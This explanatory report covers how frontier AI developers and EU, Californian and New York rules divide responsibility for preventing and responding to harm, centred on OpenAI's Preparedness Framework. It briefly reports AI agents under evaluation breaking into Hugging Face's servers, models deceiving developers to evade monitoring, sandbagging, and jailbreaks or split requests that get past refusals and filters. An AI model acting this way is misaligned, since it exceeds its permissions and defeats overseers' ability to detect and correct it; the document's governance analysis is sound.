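# How frontier AI developers divide responsibility for preventing and responding to harm

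## Preventing harm, preparing for it and responding to it

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, but Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also build such models. The abilities that make these models useful, such as writing software or explaining laboratory work, could also help someone break into a hospital's network or grow a pathogen. Most of these companies therefore publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which severe dangers the company tests for, what protections it applies and who decides whether to proceed with a model. Carrying out the framework involves researchers who train the model, testers who probe it, engineers who run its filters, investigators who follow up abuse and executives who approve its release.

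Frontier AI developers' work on harm falls into prevention, preparedness and response. Prevention makes a harmful event less likely, for example by training a model to refuse dangerous requests or by not releasing it. Preparedness means forecasting and testing for dangerous abilities, and getting protections ready before they are needed. Response starts once harm has begun, and covers detecting, containing, investigating and reporting it.

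These terms come from disaster management, where "preparedness" leans towards response. PreventionWeb's *Disasters from A to Z*, a glossary from the UN's disaster-risk office, defines it as the knowledge and capacities that let governments, organisations and individuals "anticipate, respond to and recover from" disasters. Sirens and evacuation drills are examples. AI developers use the word more broadly. People in a city on a fault line already know that earthquakes happen, but a developer has to find out whether each new model brings a danger that no earlier model posed, so testing for danger has become a large part of preparing for it. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) go further in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. They use "emergency preparedness" for measures that make an AI catastrophe less likely, and liken these to fire-resistant building codes rather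 than fire escapes, though most people would call building codes prevention.

### From design to incident

Prevention starts earliest. Developers can remove hazardous material from the training data and later train the model to refuse harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review by more than 100 experts, lists both among development-stage safeguards. Testing begins during training and increases before release. Testers give the model exam-style questions and long practical tasks, while red teams act as attackers and look for ways around its refusals.

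The company then chooses how to release the model, which determines how much it can do later. If users reach the model only through the company's servers, it can still filter, limit or withdraw the model. It loses that control permanently if it publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), as Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*.

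Zhang and colleagues list options for responding once harm has begun, including suspending access to the model, fixing the flaw and reporting to the authorities. Google made a limited suspension in February 2024, when it paused Gemini's generation of images of people after a fault came to light. Recovery follows the response and involves an investigation that looks for failures without punishing anyone, changes to the safety policy, and tabletop exercises in which staff talk through a simulated emergency. This work also helps developers prevent and prepare for future incidents.

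Prevention, preparation and response overlap in time. Companies often use their models internally before release, so an incident can happen while testers are still at work. A good response also depends on arrangements made months earlier, such as a contact at the right agency or a tested way of switching the model off. Preparation seems to be the least developed of the three. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, finds that existing models of incident response do not fit frontier AI, and calls for exercises that simulate the theft of a model or tampering with its training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats response as necessary where prevention is difficult, but notes that it is hard to prepare for unknown kinds of incident.

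### The bow-tie diagram

Safety engineers in aviation and other hazardous industries use a diagram shaped like a bow tie to separate these jobs. An unwanted event sits at the knot, with its possible causes fanning out to the left and its possible consequences to the right. The diagram also shows barriers between the causes and the event, and between the event and its consequences.

*Chapter 14 Annex D*, from Australia's military aviation regulator, the Defence Aviation Safety Authority (DASA), gives the rules for drawing a bowtie diagram. The analyst begins with a hazard, meaning a normal activity that could do harm if someone lost control of it. The "top event", at the centre of the diagram, is the moment when control is lost. It must not be the accident itself, so an engine failure qualifies because the crew can still land, but a crash does not. *Creating BowTies*, from Britain's Civil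 Aviation Authority (CAA), describes the top event as "undesirable but recoverable". The analyst then adds causes, each able to bring about the event by itself, then the consequences, and finally the barriers on both sides of the top event.

DASA sets three tests for a barrier. An auditor must be able to assess it, it must not depend on the thing it guards against, and it must work when needed. To pass the last test, a barrier has to detect the danger, decide what to do, and act. A fire detector alone fails because it can't put out a fire, but a detector wired to a sprinkler passes.

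Preparedness supplies barriers to both sides of the diagram rather than having a side of its own. When *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies the diagram to people losing control of an AI agent, it puts red teaming on the left, the prevention side. On the right, the response side, it puts shutdown protocols and a "pre-planned" incident response, which someone has to prepare before the event.

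### A novice, a model and a biological weapon

For example, a widely used model might be able to guide a novice through making a known pathogen. The top event would then be a malicious novice receiving usable instructions. The causes on the left might include hazardous papers in the training data, a jailbreak (wording that gets round the model's refusals), and a request split into steps that each look harmless.

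Training addresses the first two causes. Removing the papers from the training data reduces what the model knows, and practice against simulated attackers makes its refusals harder to bypass. Neither measure is completely effective. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes errors in data selection and says that researchers can still bypass the best current safeguards.

Capability tests measure how dangerous a model would be if its refusals failed. The most direct test is an uplift study, which compares novices who plan a harmful task with the model's help to novices who use ordinary tools. The difference between the groups' results is an estimate of marginal risk, the risk that the model adds beyond what people can already do. A test doesn't block harm by itself, and it becomes part of a barrier only if a bad result obliges someone to act.

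An output filter is a separate program that checks the model's answer and blocks it if the content looks dangerous. It can catch dangerous answers that training failed to prevent, but it requires extra computing, and some attacks get past it too. Account monitoring tracks a user's behaviour over time, so it may detect a dangerous request split into harmless steps, which a filter checking one answer at a time may miss. The company can then close the account. If a dangerous answer gets through, the incident team works out how it happened, closes the gap, restricts the model if necessary, and warns the authorities. There are further barriers outside the company, such as controls on the sale of laboratory materials.

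Whether the filter counts as prevention or response depends on which event is placed at the knot of the bow-tie. Gipiškis and colleagues draw a bow-tie for almost the same case, with the event "an AI providing information on how to create dangerous bioweapons". They put training-data filtering and red teaming on the left, as prevention, and output censoring and customer identity checks on the right, as response. That makes sense if the event is the model composing the answer, because the filter then keeps existing text from doing damage. If the event is the user receiving the text, the same filter is prevention. If it is the release of the pathogen, nearly everything an AI company can do is prevention.

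| Barrier | Event: the model composes the instructions | Event: the user receives them | Event: someone releases the pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing hazardous training data | Prevention | Prevention | Prevention |
| Output filter | Response | Prevention | Prevention |
| Closing the account after an answer got through | Response | Response | Prevention |
| Incident team's warning to the authorities | Response | Response | Prevention, if it comes in time |
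| Treating the sick | Response | Response | Response |

A company that treats the attack as the top event can truthfully classify all its work as prevention and still have no plan for when a dangerous answer reaches a user. Two companies can also appear to divide their work differently only because they describe the same filter differently. DASA allows several bow-ties for one hazard and warns against a vague top event, which is sound advice for anyone comparing AI developers.

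Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, recommend the diagram to AI developers as a simple way to examine their controls, but caution that it assumes a straight causal chain and ignores how causes and controls affect one another. These interactions matter a great deal for AI safeguards. Three barriers that each fail one time in ten would all fail together one time in a thousand if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if the same jailbreak defeated all three. Layering defences is still the standard advice, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares it to combining vaccines, masks and hand-washing. How well the layers hold is much less certain, because many controls on frontier systems lack evidence from sustained use, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes.

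### Safety frameworks and their if-then rules

In a safety framework, a developer tries to decide in advance which test results call for which barriers. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave this idea its usual form, the "if-then commitment", under which certain protections must be in place if a model has a certain ability. Zhang and colleagues report his argument that people who disagree about whether catastrophic risks are close can still agree on such a rule, because it requires little of developers until the ability appears.

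Developers start with a threat model, an account of how someone could use the AI model to cause a catastrophe. From this they derive a capability threshold, a specified level of ability that calls for more protection. Thresholds for biology often concern how much the model could help novices. Anthropic's threshold, in the version current in late 2025, was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use biological weapons. Testers then check whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it has, the company must apply safeguards that limit what users can get from the model and protect its weights from theft, since the company's filters and account monitoring don't apply to a stolen copy. Finally, the company judges the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. Some developers do this in a safety case, a structured argument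 with evidence that the risk is acceptable.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a strict framework would need. Each threshold for danger should have a matching threshold for safeguards. For example, if the model improves novices' performance by a specified amount, the filters must stop at least a specified share of attacks. The developer should explain why meeting the safeguard threshold keeps the risk tolerable, leave a margin for abilities that arrive unexpectedly, and pause if it cannot meet that threshold. Real frameworks are looser. The group reviewed twelve of them for the nonprofit SaferAI and gave them scores between 8% and 34%. It found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" applied even to actions as serious as halting development.

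Tests rarely show clearly that a model has crossed a capability threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and other developers took similar precautions that year. In practice, safeguards came to apply unless the company could show that the ability was absent. This is the more cautious approach, and it gives a lot of influence to whoever judges the evidence.

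METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept of these safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic developed the first one with METR's help and published it that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), published that August, compared the only three detailed policies then available. By December 2025 there were twelve, but eight of the twenty signatories had published none.

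Developers' safety frameworks vary in both title (responsible scaling policy, preparedness framework, frontier safety framework) and content. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine of the twelve policies included conditions for halting a release, and eight included conditions for halting development. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that outsiders often cannot compare or audit the thresholds, so a company can defend a fast release while claiming much the same commitments as its rivals. Companies can also drop their commitments, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its commitment to pause development when safeguards fell short. By then, European and Californian law had begun to turn voluntary frameworks into a legal obligation.

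### Doing, advising, deciding and checking

Doing the safety work for a release, advising on the release decision, making it and checking it are separate functions, although one person may perform several of them. Suppose the biology model has crossed its threshold and the company wants to release it. Engineers have built the filter and testers have attacked it. Someone reads the results and recommends release, delay or a stronger filter, and someone with authority decides. Later, someone who took no part should check that the tests took place and that the decision followed the rules.

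Banks and other large companies commonly arrange such functions in three lines of defence. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how this could work at an AI company. The first line runs the activity and manages its risks, and consists of research leads, product managers and the executives above them. The second line, which could include a chief risk officer or a compliance team, provides the first with expertise on risk, and also monitors and challenges it. Both lines are part of management. The third line is internal audit, which gives independent assurance to the board of directors. The board oversees all three lines, and external auditors are outside the company.

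The scheme probably took shape around the turn of the century and spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors across 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the scheme said their organisation followed it. In 2022, Schuett found no sign that the big technology companies or the AI laboratories had adopted it, though the big technology companies did have internal auditors. He also reports critics' complaints that second-line staff can be too close to the people pursuing profits, or see only what the first line chooses to show them. Critics also say the extra layers may create a false sense of security: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". There is little good evidence that the full scheme reduces risk.

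The lines do not match the four functions exactly. Releasing a model is normally a first-line decision, but an adviser who can veto the release also takes part in that decision. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer belonged to the first line or the second, because the officer's duties included both approving decisions on training or deployment and overseeing the Responsible Scaling Policy.

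The names of teams and frameworks are a poor guide to their responsibilities. Under the OpenAI Preparedness Framework that METR quoted in December 2025, the company would not deploy models with a High level of dangerous capability "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". This condition is a form of prevention because it must be met before release, although "preparedness" suggests a team that runs forecasts and drills while others decide what to ship. The framework's Safety Advisory Group advised OpenAI's leadership, as its name suggests, but it also approved the threat models from which the company derived its thresholds.

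## What European and American law requires developers to assign

The European Union, California and New York have all written rules that affect how frontier developers divide responsibility internally. The European rules are a code of practice that describes four separate responsibilities for managing risk and suggests who should hold each one. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, mostly requires a developer to publish its own arrangements and follow them. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies much of the Californian law and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

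### The European Code and its legal standing

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", meaning large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice details how companies can carry out these duties. Its Safety and Security chapter covers systemic risk (European Commission, 2025), and its other two chapters cover transparency and copyright.

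The Code is voluntary. A company that doesn't sign it must still comply with the AI Act but can choose another suitable way to do so, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. In summer 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta could therefore meet the Act's requirements without adopting the Code's division of roles. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought the Safety and Security chapter might still shape what people expect of developers outside Europe.

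The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its powers include demanding information, getting access to a model and recalling it. The experts who chaired the drafting worried that the Commission's AI Office might not be able to do this work. In a statement that accompanies the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they called for the office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff and complained that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier.

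### Four responsibilities for risk

A company that signs the chapter must define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the organisation. The Code divides this responsibility into ownership, support and monitoring, assurance, and oversight.

Executives such as the head of research or the head of product own the risks their work creates. They manage the testing, the safeguards and the response to any serious incident, and pass narrower duties to the managers below them. A different executive, perhaps a chief risk officer, supports and monitors their work and conducts risk assessments. This person must not also run research or product development. A head of internal audit, or someone in a similar post, gives the board assurance that the arrangements are adequate, with help from outside auditors where appropriate. A committee of the board oversees all of this work.

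These roles closely follow the three lines of defence. No role is dedicated to preparedness. The owners manage the risk assessment process and the executive who monitors them carries out assessments, so both help determine how dangerous a model is. The owners handle both prevention and response, so the people who run the response know the model well but may also be investigating their own decisions.

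The Code requires a signatory to allocate the four responsibilities, but the signatory can do so in whatever way suits its structure. The specific posts are optional and come from a list of arrangements that create a presumption of compliance. A company that follows the list can expect the AI Office to accept its arrangements, while one that departs from it has to show that its own version is good enough. The rule against combining the monitoring job with research or product development is on this list, so a company could break it and still argue that it complied with the Code. Smaller companies get a lighter version of the list.

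None of the four roles expressly includes the power to stop a release. The company must instead explain its decision in a Model Report, which it normally gives the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The report must justify accepting the risks, describe how the company decided to proceed, and state whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

The Safety and Security chapter also requires signatories to give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power, which testers need to run the model. The company must take "appropriate measures" to ensure that these people approach risk in a balanced way. The Code gives examples of a healthy risk culture: staff can challenge decisions about risk, they say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and the company doesn't retaliate against anyone who takes a well-founded concern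 to the authorities. These are indicators, and a company doesn't have to meet all of them.

The public may not see much of how a company allocates responsibility. The company must describe the allocation in its framework, which goes to the AI Office. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The company can also remove sensitive commercial information from the summary.

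### Reporting a serious incident in Europe

The Code's deadlines for reporting a serious incident depend on the type of harm. The company has two days if its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights. It has ten days for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must report the incident even if it has only a reasonable suspicion that its model caused the harm.

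The first report covers what happened, who suffered harm, which model was involved and what the company is doing about it. The company then updates the authorities at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and submits a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must include a root cause analysis, which traces the harm to the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed.

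Reports go to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. Companies also have to search police reports, news coverage and social media for incidents, and keep their records for at least five years. The drafters required records in advance because evidence is often scattered or overwritten by the time a company learns of an incident. Record-keeping is therefore a form of preparedness, although the Code places it under incident reporting.

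### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. He had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, and then convened experts to work out a different approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Most of the new law's duties fall on large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

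*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA's archive of AI laws, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, the security of model weights and the response to critical safety incidents. The developer must also describe how it reviews its tests and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. On the division of responsibility, the law requires only that the framework describe the company's approach to "instituting internal governance practices" that ensure it carries out the rest of the framework. The law does not mention a risk officer, a board committee or an internal auditor.

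The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising the risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

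SB 53 defines a critical safety incident much more narrowly than the European Code defines its reportable harms. The definition covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which requires a threat of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It also covers unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model, but only if someone dies or is injured as a result. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. If someone stole a model's weights and nobody was injured, the developer would therefore not normally have to report the theft in California, but would have to report it within five days under the European Code.

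A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These duties also apply to frontier developers below the revenue limit, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

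SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The company can't punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues that it has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger to public safety. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The company's officers and directors receive these disclosures at least quarterly, except for anyone the employee has accused, and this is the only task SB 53 gives specifically to them.

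Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. A company can be penalized for failing to report an incident, making a misleading statement about its compliance, or breaking its own framework. Penalizing companies for breaking their own frameworks gives voluntary promises legal force, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. If a framework requires a named committee to approve every release, skipping the committee is a violation, whereas a framework that only allows leaders to consult the committee "as appropriate", the kind of wording that Stelling and colleagues found, is much harder to break.

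### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that the amendments brought it closer to California's law but left some marked differences. Both laws cover the same ten framework topics and define a critical safety incident the same way. But the final text from the New York State Senate requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California's law requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one.

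New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that it has happened. Like California, it shortens the deadline to 24 hours when there is imminent danger. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act has no whistleblower provisions.

Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. It names the company's major owners and a first, second and third contact for the authorities. A company that doesn't file can be liable for $1,000 a day. The developers share the cost of the new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that administers the law.

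New York was still setting up this system in late 2026. The office got its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). It opened its registration portal on 10 November (Chip Dispatch, 2026, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*). A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). An Illinois law, SB 315, also starts in 2027 (Chip Dispatch, 2026).

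### Complying without naming anyone

A framework might state that "senior leaders review test results before each release, and a cross-company team responds to incidents". This would probably satisfy SB 53's internal governance requirement, even though a reader couldn't tell who the leaders are, whether anyone can overrule them or who runs the team. It would fall short of the European Code, which calls for the company to allocate responsibility for oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance. Adding job titles would fix this, because the Code does not require people's names.

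New York requires names, but the main contact's only duty under the act is to receive inquiries from the authorities, which a company lawyer with no say over any model could do. The office publishes the list of registered developers without their contact details, so the public wouldn't learn the names.

| | EU Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | Law since January 2026 | Law from 1 January 2027 |
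| Division of roles | Four responsibilities, with suggested posts | Company describes its own governance | Company describes its own governance "in detail" |
| First incident report | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Staff who raise concerns | Non-retaliation is one sign of a healthy culture | Legal protection and an anonymous channel | No provision |
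| People the company must name | None | None | Three contacts and major owners |

Vague assignments could also weaken California's whistleblower protection, which depends on an employee's responsibilities. If a company never makes clear who handles the risk of critical safety incidents, an engineer who reports a problem may have to prove that handling that risk was part of the job. Employees without that responsibility have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

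### Enforcement and incident data in 2026

From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymised annual summaries of incident reports. New York's office must do the same from 1 January 2028. Both states exempt the individual reports from their public records laws.

In an early accusation under SB 53, a watchdog group alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI disputed this. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

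A more serious test of the law came in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At a state hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. This is consistent with the law's definition, under which a cyberattack that injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage qualifies only if it involves the kind of deception described above. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either, and that OpenAI was asking for stronger rules. In November, California sued OpenAI over the break-in. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement,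 Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited unfair-competition and nuisance law on its first page.

The European Code seems better suited to such a case because its five-day deadline covers serious cyberattacks whether or not anyone is hurt. It is less clear how far the deadline applies to experimental models that a company has never offered in Europe, although the Code's reporting duties cover a model's entire life cycle.

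In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome (DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it lets California accept reports made under equivalent federal rules instead of those required by the state law.

New York's law would not have covered the Hugging Face attack either, because it uses California's definition of a critical safety incident. But its office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so the state could require developers to disclose more about such attacks without a new law.

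## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the people who run it

OpenAI has two public safety frameworks. It wrote the Preparedness Framework on its own initiative in December 2023 and uses it to judge whether a model is too dangerous to develop or release. In May 2026 it added the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European rules. The Preparedness Framework gives most of the detail on who decides whether to release a model, while the Frontier Governance Framework describes how the company responds to incidents.

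The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second, dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version by early December.

### Which dangers the framework covers

The Preparedness Framework covers only "severe harm", which by OpenAI's definition kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. California's SB 53 sets a much lower threshold. OpenAI handles smaller harms elsewhere in its safety work, and argues that the high threshold keeps enough attention on the gravest risks.

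OpenAI makes a dangerous ability a Tracked Category, and measures it at each release the framework covers, if its risk passes five tests. The risk must be plausible, meaning that someone can trace a path from the model to severe harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the ability. The potential harm must be severe and "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it on the same scale or at the same cost with existing tools, such as those of 2021. It must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, which excludes slow harms that society could still reverse, however large. Three categories pass: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement.

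OpenAI tracked persuasion as a category in the first version of the framework but dropped it from the second because it did not fit the criteria. The company added that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised to handle persuasion through its rules on model behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its tools, and investigations of influence operations. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that society has to respond too but did not think this let OpenAI "off the hook". The old Critical threshold had described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act, which is hard to dismiss as a minor harm. He also quoted an assessment, generated by OpenAI's o3 model, in favour of bringing persuasion back at least as a subject for research.

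OpenAI keeps a second list, called Research Categories, for abilities that worry it but do not yet pass the five tests. The list includes a model's ability to sandbag (deliberately do badly on a test), undermine safeguards, copy itself and survive without human help, and work for long periods without direction. Nuclear and radiological weapons are also on the list, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified and OpenAI cannot fully study the risk on its own.

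### High and Critical capability

Each tracked category has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability significantly widens an existing route to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could open a new kind of route.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering process without people |
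| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

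A High model needs protection from theft during development and sufficient safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs sufficient safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never intends to release it.

The duties vary by category. A model with High cyber capability also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside OpenAI, because a model that could disable the company's monitoring might hide every other danger. For High self-improvement, the table of duties lists only security controls. The framework lists no safeguards for Critical capability in any category, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them.

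OpenAI expected to fill this gap before any model became Critical. But according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it designated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026, while the 2025 text was still in force.

### A release decision, from the first test to the board

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that might help a novice make a known pathogen. Staff first run automated tests, each of which has a preset score that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. The questions cover five stages, from the idea for a biological weapon to the release of the agent. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since people may later find better ways to draw them out.

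The framework attributes this testing only to "our team", but in an update on its voluntary commitments that February, OpenAI (2025) gave the preparedness team the job of identifying, forecasting and measuring dangerous abilities. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of safety leaders from different parts of the company.

The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", which might be a laboratory study or red-teaming by experts. It weighs all the evidence and doesn't have to follow the scores. It also makes the final decision on whether the framework applies to a model when that is unclear.

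If the pathogen model has reached High, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report. It covers each way the harm could happen, the safeguards against it, how well they work, and the risk that remains. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose others, such as releasing the model only to vetted laboratories. Under the framework, the group should keep its demands as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

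Appendix B gives the decision to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. This person can accept or reject the recommendation, accepts any residual risk on the company's behalf, and must provide the resources for safeguards. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster" a release by declining to finish its review.

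Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who settles any disagreement within it. The advisers therefore owe their seats to the person they advise, which makes it harder for them to oppose a launch. However, OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information, so they would probably be able to find out if the chief executive overruled the group.

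If a severe risk develops quickly, staff can ask the group for an urgent review, and its chair should coordinate an immediate response with leadership.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees management. Under Appendix B, the committee can examine the company's processes, review decisions and demand reports. The board "may reverse a decision" or order a different course, and the framework gives no one else the power to overrule the chief executive.

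The committee has since gained firmer authority. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, controlled by a nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation. The committee is part of the nonprofit's board. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that criticised the restructuring, explains that agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware allow the committee itself to require safeguards, up to halting a release. The agreements also require the corporation's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security.

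Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee, which had four members when the Associated Press interviewed him. He later testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said its requests for more data had also caused delays on many other occasions, and he reported no pushback. His testimony is unusually direct evidence that people outside management can slow a release at a frontier developer, although the public does not know which models were involved or what worried the committee.

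Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can do much more than this. The committee's members work part-time, and the group found no public sign of staff assigned to help them oversee the company. Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the corporation's board. OpenAI had agreed to add a second such director within a year of the restructuring but had not named one by September 2026. As a result, most of the people who supervise the company for the nonprofit also help run it.

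### The Head of Preparedness

Aleksander Madry, a professor at MIT, was the first person to lead OpenAI's preparedness work. He moved to research on reasoning in July 2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela succeeded him but left the role in 2025. OpenAI had no permanent replacement when it advertised for a Head of Preparedness that December.

According to the advertisement, the new head would be responsible for the framework's technical strategy and for carrying it out. The duties included building capability tests and threat models, coordinating safeguards in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, making sure that test results informed launch decisions, and revising the framework as new risks appeared.

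Dylan Scandinaro came from Anthropic to take the post in February 2026. About five months later, OpenAI divided the work among subject leads, and he stayed on with a narrower role covering AI that improves itself, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI denies that it disbanded the preparedness team.

Appendix B gives the Head of Preparedness no part in the decision. It mentions only a "safety organization leader", who oversees the framework with the Safety Advisory Group. The framework does not list the group's members. The head may well be one of them, but has no separate right to stop a model. If Scandinaro had thought the pathogen model too dangerous to release, he would have had to persuade the group, and the chief executive would then have had to agree with it.

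### Who trains the model to behave

In February 2025, OpenAI had separate teams for preparedness, preventing harm and much of the response to it. The preparedness team measured what models could do. In an update that month, OpenAI assigned the job of training models to behave well to its safety and alignment research teams, which were to make them robust, reliable and faithful to human intentions. Platform safety teams wrote the usage policies, watched how people and models behaved after release, acted against abuse, and passed what they learned back to the researchers.

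The alignment researchers' work depends on a description of good behaviour. OpenAI publishes one, the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should act and which instructions they should follow. The Preparedness Framework cites the Model Spec's ban on manipulating political views as one reason it no longer tracks persuasion. It also lists adherence to detailed specs among possible safeguards against a misbehaving model.

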